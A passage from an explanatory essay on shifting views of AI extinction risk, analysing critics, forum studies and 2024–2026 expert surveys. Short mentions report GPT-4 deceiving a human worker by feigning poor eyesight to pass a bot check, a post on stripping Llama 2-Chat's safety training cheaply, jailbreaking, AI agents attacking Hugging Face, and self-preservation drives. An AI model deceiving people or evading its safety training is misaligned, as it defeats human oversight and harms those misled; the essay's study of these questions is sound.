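Other critics objected that extinction was getting too much attention. The pause letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others. All three promptly criticised the letter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said. She also said that the letter treated questionable ideas as given and set priorities that suited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, to which the Musk Foundation was a major donor.

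These harms include AI systems treating people differently because of their race or sex. Regulators have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so focusing on a hypothetical superintelligence may take attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Some critics also connected the letter with longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Someone who gives enough weight to future generations may think reducing even a small risk of extinction matters more than addressing an injustice that is certain and happening today.

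The people raising the alarm also paid attention to present harms. The letter's first questions were about propaganda and jobs, and its proposals included watermarks on AI output and legal liability for damage. The Center for AI Safety's press release called it "crucial" to address the harms that people were already feeling. Bengio had worked on discrimination by AI systems, and on the 2017–18 Montreal Declaration for responsible AI, well before he worried much about extinction. These examples show that one person can care about both problems, but governments might still neglect one of them. Some remedies, such as liability and independent testing, could help with both, but a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would do nothing about a biased hiring program already in use.

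Much of this dispute is about how likely extinction is. Effort spent on preventing it is wasted if the chance is negligible, but not if it is anywhere near the 5% that the median researcher gave AI Impacts. Calling the risk a distraction therefore assumes that the chance is negligible, which is the point in dispute.

Some critics have not softened. Bender made her case in a 2025 book, *The AI Con*, written with the sociologist Alex Hanna. In October 2026 Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called superintelligence a science-fiction term and said it was "very, very harmful" for such talk to dominate public debate, according to Cerf's *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026). He thought it damaged technological development and discouraged young people. Jordan said the existential worry came from naive young company employees, many of them not really engineers, and not from researchers.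 Hinton, Bengio and the thousands of published researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys do not fit that description, though it may fit some of the people who worry.

### Fear as marketing

*Afraid of AI?*, a Los Angeles Times column published the same week the pause letter made news in 2023, argued that the startups selling AI wanted people to be afraid of it, because warning that a product might end the world can also advertise how powerful it is. Bender made a similar point when she called the letter a "hot mess".

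Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) discussed a story from GPT-4's system card, the document in which OpenAI described its testing of the model. According to the card, GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out bots. The magazine complained that the card leaves out the prompts and help that people gave the model. It added that companies publish these cards voluntarily, and suggested that frightening stories in them might be "the best advertising money can't buy".

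Another version of the argument is that strict regulation can protect large companies from small rivals that cannot afford to comply. *The psychology of AI doom*, published by Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that alarm lets a company present its own product as the safe one, and that new rules create business for firms that help others follow them. It also describes people who gave mild warnings, enjoyed the attention and became more alarmist. Bengio's account is nearly the opposite, with self-interest leading researchers to play down the danger. Both pressures are probably real, but neither is evidence of how large the danger is.

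The best reply is that the fear is older than the companies. Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro had all made their arguments by 2008, while OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Some founders already had this fear when they started their companies. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

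The companies also have not behaved as they would if the argument were right. If fear were simply good for sales, Meta's leaders would have had as much reason as Altman to sign the extinction statement, but they did not sign it. The heads of Amazon and Nvidia have downplayed the danger too. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to gain from regulation. Hinton left his job at Google before he warned of the danger, and Bengio had spent his career mainly in universities.

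Still, an executive's sincere belief about the danger can also help the company. By late 2023 Altman was saying he did not think everyone would go extinct. Perhaps he found the models reassuring, or perhaps the warnings had stopped helping OpenAI. Three years later, as Kennedy pointed out, Amodei's warnings did not put off investors when Anthropic sold shares to the public. The investor Paul Kedrosky told her that buying the shares felt like catching "the last plane out of Saigon", a last chance to make money before something worse happened. Because executives have so much money at stake, it is reasonable to discount what they say about the danger, whether alarming or reassuring. That is no reason to discount Hinton and Bengio, who reached their conclusions by an argument anyone can check.

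## What programmers and forum members said

Unlike Hinton and Bengio, who explained at length why they had become more worried, most programmers have never published a view on AI catastrophe, so the evidence about them comes from forum posts, comments scored by software and a few surveys that anyone could answer. LessWrong has the best records. Its members wrote more about existing systems after ChatGPT was released, and they now expect powerful AI decades sooner than they did in 2011. Comments about AI on Hacker News and Reddit have become gloomier, though often for reasons unrelated to extinction.

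### LessWrong posts before and after ChatGPT

Researchers collected 884 posts under LessWrong's "ai-risk" and "alignment" tags from 30 November 2021 to 30 November 2023, the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. Reading a sample closely, they distinguished "abstract" risk, the older argument about a future superintelligence that kills everyone in pursuit of its own goals, from "tangible" risk, which was mostly about people misusing existing systems. One post on tangible risk described removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat model with a single graphics processor and less than $200. A post on abstract risk argued that a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal would very probably kill everyone if carried out.

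To sort all 884 posts, the team wrote 32 example sentences for each category. One of the abstract examples was "Nanobots could disassemble all matter on Earth to create paperclips". A language model converted every example and post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the classifier measured how close each post was to the examples. Closeness to the nearest example made up 70% of a post's score in a category, and average closeness to all 32 made up the other 30%. Each post went into the category where it scored higher.

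Three people then sorted 40 of the posts independently and conferred to agree on an answer for each. The classifier gave the same answer for 34 of them (85%). Any two of the people had agreed only 80% of the time before conferring, so the classifier did about as well as anyone could expect. But because the sample was small, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 71% to 93%.

The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT to 39.5% after it. In a stricter test, the team dropped the posts the classifier was least sure about and measured how far each remaining post leaned towards one category. They still found a moderate shift of 0.41 standard deviations. The same test around GPT-4's release in March 2023 gave 0.29, but this was no longer statistically significant when the team raised the confidence threshold further. Twelve of the fifteen months before GPT-4 also came before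 ChatGPT, so the second comparison partly repeats the first and is weak evidence that GPT-4 had an effect of its own.

Part of the shift may come from the method. One of the tangible examples was "ChatGPT can be jailbroken to generate harmful content and bypass safety protocols". Posts written before ChatGPT existed could not mention it, so later posts may have scored as more tangible just for naming it. The team had also based the two categories on two topics it chose partly because activity in them seemed to change around the releases, which made finding a change more likely.

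Even if the shift is real, it shows only that members changed what they wrote about. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 30% throughout might have written about superintelligence in 2022 and jailbreaks in 2023, when there was a chatbot to test. The share of abstract posts can also fall while their number grows, and activity in the main abstract topic spiked after ChatGPT. About 60% of posts were still abstract in the second year. Tangible risk is not necessarily milder either, since people might misuse an existing model to do enormous harm. The team found that writers of both kinds of post were concerned about catastrophe.

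The researchers also considered whether LessWrong had split into two camps, and concluded that most members were taking part in one conversation whose balance had shifted. Only 3.8% of authors had written in both of the original topics, but the human coders found that many posts mixed the two kinds of risk. When the team counted every classified post, it reported that 94% of authors had written in both categories. That share fell to 2.3% when it counted only the most clear-cut posts.

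The 94% cannot be a share of all the authors. The collection had about 450 authors, but the classifier put at most 349 posts in the tangible category, so at least a fifth of the authors had no post in it. The team may have counted some mixed posts towards both categories. The mixed posts are better evidence against a split, because they show the same person discussing both dangers together. The overlap figures also don't show whether established members began writing about different things or newcomers with different interests arrived after ChatGPT.

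### What LessWrong members told each other's surveys

LessWrong members have surveyed one another since 2009. Early on, most respondents did not think AI was the greatest danger. In *2011 Survey Results*, 17.8% of the 1,090 respondents chose an engineered pandemic as the most likely global catastrophe, and 16.5% chose unfriendly AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with ours. The 2012 survey asked 1,195 people which disaster was "most likely to wipe out greater than 90% of humanity" before 2100. An engineered pandemic came first with 23%, and unfriendly AI came third with 13.5%, just behind environmental collapse.

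Members gave reasons for this in the discussion that followed. One thought an engineered pandemic might be possible quite soon, whereas unfriendly AI still depended on a breakthrough, and nobody could predict when it would come. Another pointed out that a person could think other disasters more likely and still consider safe AI the best protection against them. The fall from 16.5% to 13.5% probably means little, because nearly half of the 2012 respondents said they had not taken an earlier survey.

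*2011 Survey Results* records that more involved members were more likely to name unfriendly AI and gave a higher chance of catastrophe overall. One commenter measured involvement for 822 respondents by combining their time in the community, their forum points and how much of Yudkowsky's writing they had read. A single survey cannot show whether the forum persuaded these members or whether people who already found its arguments convincing stayed longer.

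The published results for 2023 and 2024 do not include the question about the likeliest disaster, so they cannot show whether AI has since moved into first place. They do include two other questions that members also answered in 2011. One was about the chance that a catastrophe from any cause will kill more than 90% of humanity by 2100. The other was about the year of the "singularity", a loosely defined point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes extremely fast.

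| Survey | Respondents | Share working or studying in AI | Median chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Median year of singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 3.9% | 20% | 2080 |
| 2023 | 558 | 15.6% | wording unclear | 2040 |
| 2024 | 279 | 15.4% | 30% | 2040 |

The 2011 question was about the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and the median answer was 80%, which implies a 20% chance of having one. In 2023 the question's heading referred to the chance of a catastrophe but the text below it referred to the chance of avoiding one, so those answers are hard to use. The organiser corrected this in 2024. The rise from 20% to 30% might reflect greater fear of AI, or of war or pandemics.

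The expected date of the singularity moved earlier by 40 years, and much of that change happened between 2016 and 2022. At least three-quarters of the 2016 respondents gave a later year than the 2022 median. But the number of respondents fell from 3,083 in 2016 to 186 in 2022, and those who still took part may have been unusually interested in the forum's main subjects.

The respondents had also changed. The share working or studying in AI was four times as high in 2023 as in 2011, and 65% of the 2023 respondents had never taken an earlier survey. People who work on AI may expect it to arrive sooner, so their larger share could explain some of the shift. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because more than four-fifths of respondents still worked or studied in other fields. The median moved by 40 years, so many of them probably also expected AI sooner than earlier respondents from outside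 AI had.

Not all LessWrong members share the forum's preoccupation with AI. In 2023 they rated, from 1 to 10, how good it had been for the world that LessWrong had become "extremely heavy in AI alignment content" over three years. The median answer was 7, but AI content was a common answer for both the best and the worst thing about the site. In 2024, 47% said they did not consider themselves members of the AI alignment community. Judging LessWrong's opinions by its posts on AI would miss many of these people.

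### Effective altruists

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant estimated that about half of the top posts there were about AI. Another reported that 31% of respondents to the movement's 2024 survey had picked AI risk as their top cause, while somewhere between 86% and 96% were concerned about it. The share of top posts about AI therefore overstated how many members put AI first, but understated how many worried about it at all. The survey figures also don't measure how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. A person may choose AI as the top cause because few others work on it, or because even a small chance of extinction seems worth preventing.

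In February 2026, 59 leaders of the effective altruism movement and of AI safety organisations, who were due to attend a summit on existential security, agreed to share their survey answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. They expected a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2033. These invited leaders do not represent most effective altruists, let alone most programmers.

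### Hacker News and Reddit

Hacker News has a much broader audience of programmers than LessWrong. In April 2026 a user called easygenes (2026), in *Sixteen year trends in AI doom on HN*, announced an April Fools' project that was also a serious attempt to measure the site's mood. The project used an AI model to score every top post since 2010, along with its top comments, for "disgruntled AI pessimism", producing more than 300,000 scores. Pessimism had roughly doubled each year since ChatGPT's release and was at a record high. Visitors could use the scores to hide pessimistic posts or show only those posts.

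"Disgruntled AI pessimism" covers very different complaints. One programmer may be annoyed by a chatbot that writes bad code, another may fear losing a job to one that writes good code, and a third may fear that AI will kill everyone. All three could get a high score, although the first thinks AI is too weak and the third thinks it will become too strong. The score could therefore double without any increase in fear of catastrophe.

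The total amount of AI pessimism might also rise because people talk about AI more. Suppose a quarter of AI discussions are pessimistic every year, and AI discussions grow from 4% to 32% of the site's top posts in three years. The total would double each year, even though people discussing AI were no gloomier. Dividing the number of pessimistic AI discussions by the number of all AI discussions would remove this effect, but easygenes describes no such calculation. The description also includes no comparison with human readers, which is a serious gap because the judge had to recognise the same attitude in comments written sixteen years apart, and the project's author already suspected that the site had become more negative.

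Hacker News users are critical of most things. In *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, Dubach reports that a classifier labeled nearly 65% of the text in a sample of 32,000 posts and 340,000 comments as negative. Dubach suspected that the classifier labeled too much text negative, but six different models all labeled more text negative than positive. Much of the negative text was ordinary technical criticism, such as complaints about software or doubts about a company's announcement. A steady habit of complaining cannot explain why pessimism rose, but it means users will complain about AI more often if they discuss it more often.

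Negative posts also averaged more points from readers' votes, 35.6 compared with 28 for all posts. If 65% of posts were negative, the rest averaged about 14. easygenes scored top posts, so that sample was probably gloomier than what a typical reader would have written. Dubach could not tell whether negativity attracted votes or controversial subjects attracted both negativity and votes.

The mood also depends on the topic. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (2025) examined Hacker News discussions of AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Positive comments outnumbered negative ones, and the overall attitude was close to neutral. This shows that programmers were not uniformly hostile to AI, but it is compatible with growing pessimism elsewhere on the site, since programmers may welcome a free tool and still resent the industry behind it.

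Raghupathi, Ren and Kulkarni analysed 28,819 Reddit comments written between March 2015 and May 2024. All were about AI, so the study avoids the problem of AI becoming a more popular subject. Average sentiment fell from +0.320 in 2015 to +0.053 in 2024, on a scale from −1 to +1. Negative comments made up 31.9% of the total before ChatGPT's release and 35.1% after it. That rise is much smaller than the annual doubling on Hacker News. The sites and methods differ, but the contrast makes it more plausible that much of the doubling came from people talking about AI more.

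The Reddit comments were mostly about dangers other than human extinction. The main topics were facial recognition, biased algorithms, AI ethics and misinformation on social media, and discussion of regulation connected nearly all of them. So people could have become much more negative about AI over these nine years without thinking it any more likely to end humanity.

The sentiment scores are also crude. They came from a program that adds up positive and negative words, so a prediction of disaster written in cheerful language could count as positive. A second program, which sorts words into emotional and other categories, explained only about 5% of the variation in the scores. Raghupathi and colleagues also wrongly call the product released in November 2022 "ChatGPT 5.2", which lowers confidence in the paper's other details. The long decline in sentiment is probably real because it is large,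 but the small change after ChatGPT is less certain.

### Working programmers

The largest survey to ask programmers about the dangers of AI took place in January 2018, almost five years before ChatGPT. More than 100,000 people answered the 30-minute questionnaire, according to *The 2018 Developer Survey Results are Live* (2018), an announcement from Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers that ran the survey. Computer Weekly's *Coders feel responsible for impact of artificial intelligence on society* reported that they came from 183 countries. Respondents chose what they considered the most dangerous and most exciting aspects of AI from short lists.

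Developers were more excited than afraid about automation. Dice's *Artificial Intelligence Doesn't Scare Developers* (2018) reported that 40.8% considered "increasing automation of jobs" the most exciting aspect of AI, while 19.8% considered it the most dangerous. About 28% were most concerned about algorithms making important decisions. Roughly another 28% considered AI surpassing human intelligence the greatest danger, but 23.3% considered it the most exciting prospect.

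This ranking does not measure how likely respondents thought each danger was. Someone could choose AI surpassing human intelligence without believing that it would cause extinction, or even that it would happen. Still, the idea was familiar enough in 2018 for many programmers to choose it over job losses, which Ng had named as the more pressing concern.

The survey received more than 100,000 responses, but its respondents were self-selected, and a larger sample does not correct that kind of bias. In *Public Data Release of Stack Overflow's 2018 Developer Survey*, Silge (2018) warned that groups already underrepresented in technology had responded at especially low rates. The survey was also conducted in January 2018, so it cannot show what programmers concluded once they began using AI to write code.

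Programmers have since written a great deal about those tools, but mostly about how well they work. *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (Rumriankit, 2026) gathered 43,806 possibly relevant reports and requests filed about the code editor Visual Studio Code between January 2021 and June 2026. The discussion moved from tools that complete a line of code to chatbots, and then to agents that carry out programming tasks. These reports can show what programmers want from AI and what frustrates them, but a complaint that an agent deleted the wrong file does not show whether the person who filed it now fears losing control of more capable systems.

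There is very little evidence about ordinary engineers' views. Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample of them how probable an AI catastrophe is, let alone repeated the question. The LessWrong surveys come closest, since about a third of the 2023 respondents worked or studied in practical computing, but those were programmers who had chosen to read LessWrong. Engineers who use AI every day and never argue about it online could have become more or less worried since 2018, and none of these sources would show it.

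## 2024 to mid-2026: expert surveys that seem to disagree

AI researchers are much easier to survey than ordinary engineers because their names are on published papers. Between 2024 and mid-2026, several teams asked researchers and other experts about the dangers of AI. Two of the headline results look contradictory but can both be accurate, because the teams surveyed different groups and asked different questions. In one survey, only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry. In the other, experts gave most kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

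### What worries researchers most

The 3% comes from a team at University College London that objected to the way AI Impacts surveys researchers. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking for the probability of human extinction treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. The team preferred to ask people what worried them without suggesting an answer.

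Between 20 June and 22 July 2024 the team emailed a random selection of 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository since 2020. The team offered no payment, and the response rate was 7.6%, about half that of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. It analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reported the first results, and a closer analysis of researchers' worries followed a year later.

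The open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it. The team sorted the answers into about 50 categories, with up to three per answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 54% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks.

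The 3.4% leaves out some people whose worries were closely related. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, although permanent loss of control would count as an AI catastrophe. Since one answer could go into several categories, the share in at least one of the three was between 4.0% and 8.4%. Some people who wrote about malicious use may have had an engineered pandemic in mind. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of those who worried about misuse described a specific case, and accepts that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". Even so, at least nine in ten researchers wrote about something other than extinction or loss of control.

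Open questions also produce much lower percentages than lists. When the same people picked harms from a list, 77% chose misinformation, almost nine times the share who named it unprompted. The list let them tick everything they considered a problem, while the open question made them choose one, so the gap doesn't mean they had become more worried.

So a low share for existential risk is compatible with a widespread belief that extinction is possible. Imagine a researcher who thinks that AI is almost certain to flood public debate with falsehoods, will probably bring better medicine and faster science, and has a 5% chance of causing human extinction. That researcher could answer four questions like this:

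| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What one thing most worries you about AI? | Misinformation |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Yes |
| What is the probability that AI causes human extinction? | 5% |
| Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | Yes |

If 97 of 100 researchers answered this way, and the other three named extinction and gave it 50%, UCL would report that 3% were most worried about existential risk. AI Impacts would report a median of 5%, as it did in 2022 and 2023.

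Researchers may worry more about misinformation than about a one-in-twenty chance that everyone dies because misinformation is already happening and they can see it every day. That chance is equivalent to about 400 million expected deaths, but few people decide what worries them most by multiplying probabilities by death tolls, and the respondents were not asked to.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Their data only partly support this, because 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The survey did not define the term, so some respondents may have had a fairly modest system in mind. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, against 1% of those who did not), but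 they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

The survey is good evidence that most researchers were not focused on extinction in mid-2024. But it is getting old because, as Tech Brew pointed out, the team collected its answers before there were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. AI Impacts collected slightly later answers in its own 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

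Other surveys from these years found that researchers can be hopeful and worried at once. A 2025 study by Luye Bao and colleagues, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they rated AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, thought both were high, while 20.6% were simply positive. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found them more optimistic than the public but just as keen on more regulation. In a survey of 475 members of the scientific society AAAI, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, which gives them less reason to fear a superintelligence soon, whatever they think it would do.

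### Tools or agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out why some experts are worried and others aren't. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth in AI safety. The safety researchers came mostly from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also attended. The safety researchers' published average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so they seem to be based on only seven people.

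Participants rated how far they agreed with nine statements that Field had drawn from earlier interviews with AI researchers. People who thought that future AIs would be "tools without their own goals or drives" were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Others expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and tended to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field calls these worldviews "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

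Many people do not fit neatly into either cluster of opinions. The paper gives both 77% and 78% as the share who agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and reports that 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". Those shares add up to about 120%, so at least a fifth of participants must have agreed with both statements. That is a reasonable position, since a person may think newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want specialists to work on it.

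The 78% is therefore compatible with UCL's 3%. Agreeing that somebody should be concerned takes much less conviction than naming existential risk as one's own greatest worry. A researcher who put the chance of disaster at 1% could still agree.

Field also asked how well participants knew several terms, including "instrumental convergence", the name for Omohundro's point that most goals favour the same subgoals. Field writes in the paper's summary that only 21% had heard of the term, but 21% is actually the share who said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little.

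### Does ignorance explain the lack of worry?

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they do not know the AI safety literature, rather than because they have read it and disagree. Some evidence supports this. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

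But the second relationship is weak, with a correlation of −0.23 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated. In the conclusion, Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong, which this figure does not support.

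Causation could also run the other way, because people who fear that AI will escape human control have a reason to read about how to supervise it, and some make a career of it. The seven safety researchers are the obvious example. Judging by their average score, none of them agreed that we can always turn AI off, and they probably all knew what scalable oversight was. Only 20 to 25 participants were familiar with the term. Without the seven researchers, the share of those participants who agreed would rise from 15% to about 22%. That is still well below 41%, but it is three or four people out of fewer than twenty.

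People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Field found that 43% of these experts were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", a textbook name for choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data. Anyone who trains neural networks does something like this. Similarly, 51% of participants expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, while 63% did not know the term "instrumental convergence", so at least 14% must have accepted roughly the conclusion without knowing the term.

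An experiment in the same survey tested the explanation more directly. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, then asked for their opinions again. Three warned about advanced technology: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a Wired article that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. If people were unworried mainly because they had never encountered the arguments, the first three texts should have increased their worry more than the fourth did.

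Participants became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the different texts had similar effects. This counts against the idea that a little information would persuade sceptics. Longer study might still have an effect, since the reading took less than five minutes. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so only a large effect would have been detectable.

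Field's results, together with the small effect of extra thought in AI Impacts' much larger sample, suggest that unfamiliarity explains only a small part of researchers' lack of concern.

### People who already consider the danger serious

The 59 leaders of effective altruist and AI safety organisations who shared their answers before a summit in February 2026 were far more worried. Their median answer to "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Nobody answered below 5% or above 95%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

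The question did not mention AI. Most respondents probably had AI in mind, given their jobs and the subject of the summit, but one wrote that most of their probability came from events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, though not necessarily bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The 25% therefore should not be read as the chance that AI kills everyone.

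The leaders also disagreed about which kind of AI catastrophe needed the most attention. Of the 59, 43 wanted their community to spend more on preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, the leaders wanted to spend slightly less on preventing takeover by a misaligned AI, although those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more. Many of them now worried as much about people misusing AI that follows orders as about the misaligned AI described in Bostrom's book.

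Like any survey of the safety community, this one was almost certain to produce a high figure because of whom it sampled. Some members of the community complained that the invitations favoured one circle and left out others, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. It is hard to say whether a broader set of leaders would have given a higher or lower figure.

### What counts as a catastrophe

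*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) produced the most alarming headline of the period. It surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

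The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to AI misalignment. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". When they assumed that governments and companies would take no new precautions, their average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Even false information averaged 12.8%. When the experts assumed practical, affordable precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%, but none fell below 5%.

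Saeri and colleagues defined "catastrophic" broadly. A harm qualified if it caused more than a million deaths (about one in 8,000 people alive today), more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. They had first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when a trial of the questionnaire showed that some of the harms already cost more than that each year. An expert could therefore give false information a 12.8% chance of being catastrophic without expecting it to threaten humanity's survival.

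It would also be wrong to add up the 18 probabilities or treat them as independent, because many of the risks overlap and one disaster could count under several of them. Saeri and colleagues warn against this and against reading the figures as measured frequencies. The panelists were AI risk specialists, some had put themselves forward, and each rated only the risks in their own field, where they may have been especially worried. The published figures are also means, not medians.

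The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about two thresholds, so their answers show how much the threshold matters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. The institute plans to follow them for three years, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

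Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel's median expert estimated a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The panel also estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute asked for separate estimates for a "slow" future, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a "rapid" one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

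| LEAP experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For the same year, 2050, the experts thought the smaller event was at least twelve times as likely as the larger one. Someone who read only one of these answers could describe the experts as expecting an AI disaster or as thinking one very unlikely, depending on which one they read.

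The LEAP experts' answers also suggest that the Delphi study's results were less extreme than they look. The median LEAP expert gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happened by 2050, would happen by 2031. A quarter of 62% is about 15%, in the same range as the Delphi probabilities for the most serious risks. The comparison is rough, and the Delphi experts were probably still more pessimistic, because their standard of a million deaths is far stricter than 50. But both studies used the same financial threshold, and much of the apparent gap disappears when the definitions are closer.

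Another LEAP result is relevant to why AI Impacts' median stayed at 5% while researchers' forecasts for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. LEAP experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if progress was rapid. They wrote that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Although asking about both futures together probably encouraged people to give different answers, and the two futures also differ in how capable AI becomes, the experts clearly thought the pace of progress mattered.

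Experts on the panel have slightly raised their estimate of AI's importance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On its scale, 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, so a change in the panel's membership cannot explain the rise. The scale includes both good and bad effects, so it does not show whether the experts had become more afraid. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

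The median LEAP expert expected human-level AI by 2050, assuming it came before 2100, while the safety leaders expected it by 2033. LEAP's question was unusual because it asked when most of the panel would agree that such AI existed. Questions like this are easy to misreport. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that, after criticism on a forum, the institute corrected its account of an earlier question that had asked panellists to predict one another's judgements. The wording probably does not explain all of the 17-year gap, because the safety leaders' definition included physical jobs, which several of them said had made their dates later, while LEAP's excluded them.

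### Security and foreign policy experts

Two surveys from the spring and summer of 2026 covered people who make policy or advise on it. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, including former under secretaries and retired generals, between 30 April and 15 July. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compared each person's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe with the highest risk that person would accept. Most respondents' estimates equalled or exceeded their own limits.

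This measures tolerance for risk as much as fear of it. Someone who estimates the risk at 1% and would accept only 0.5% counts towards the majority, while someone who estimates 20% and would accept 25% does not. People who gave the same figure for both also count towards the majority. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, funded the project. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) records that the survey closed before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

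The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, collected 362 responses from foreign policy experts, mostly in North America, between 30 April and 16 June. Only 17% of those who gave their profession worked in AI or computer science. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that more than 80% expected global AI rules to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035, and only 5% thought their domestic institutions were keeping pace. The published results contain no estimate of the chance of extinction. They are relevant to catastrophe mainly because many AI optimists, including some of the 2022 tournament forecasters, had counted on governments to control dangerous systems.

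### Wording and people compared

| Respondents | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,260 published AI researchers (O'Donovan and colleagues) | June–July 2024 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3.4% existential risk |
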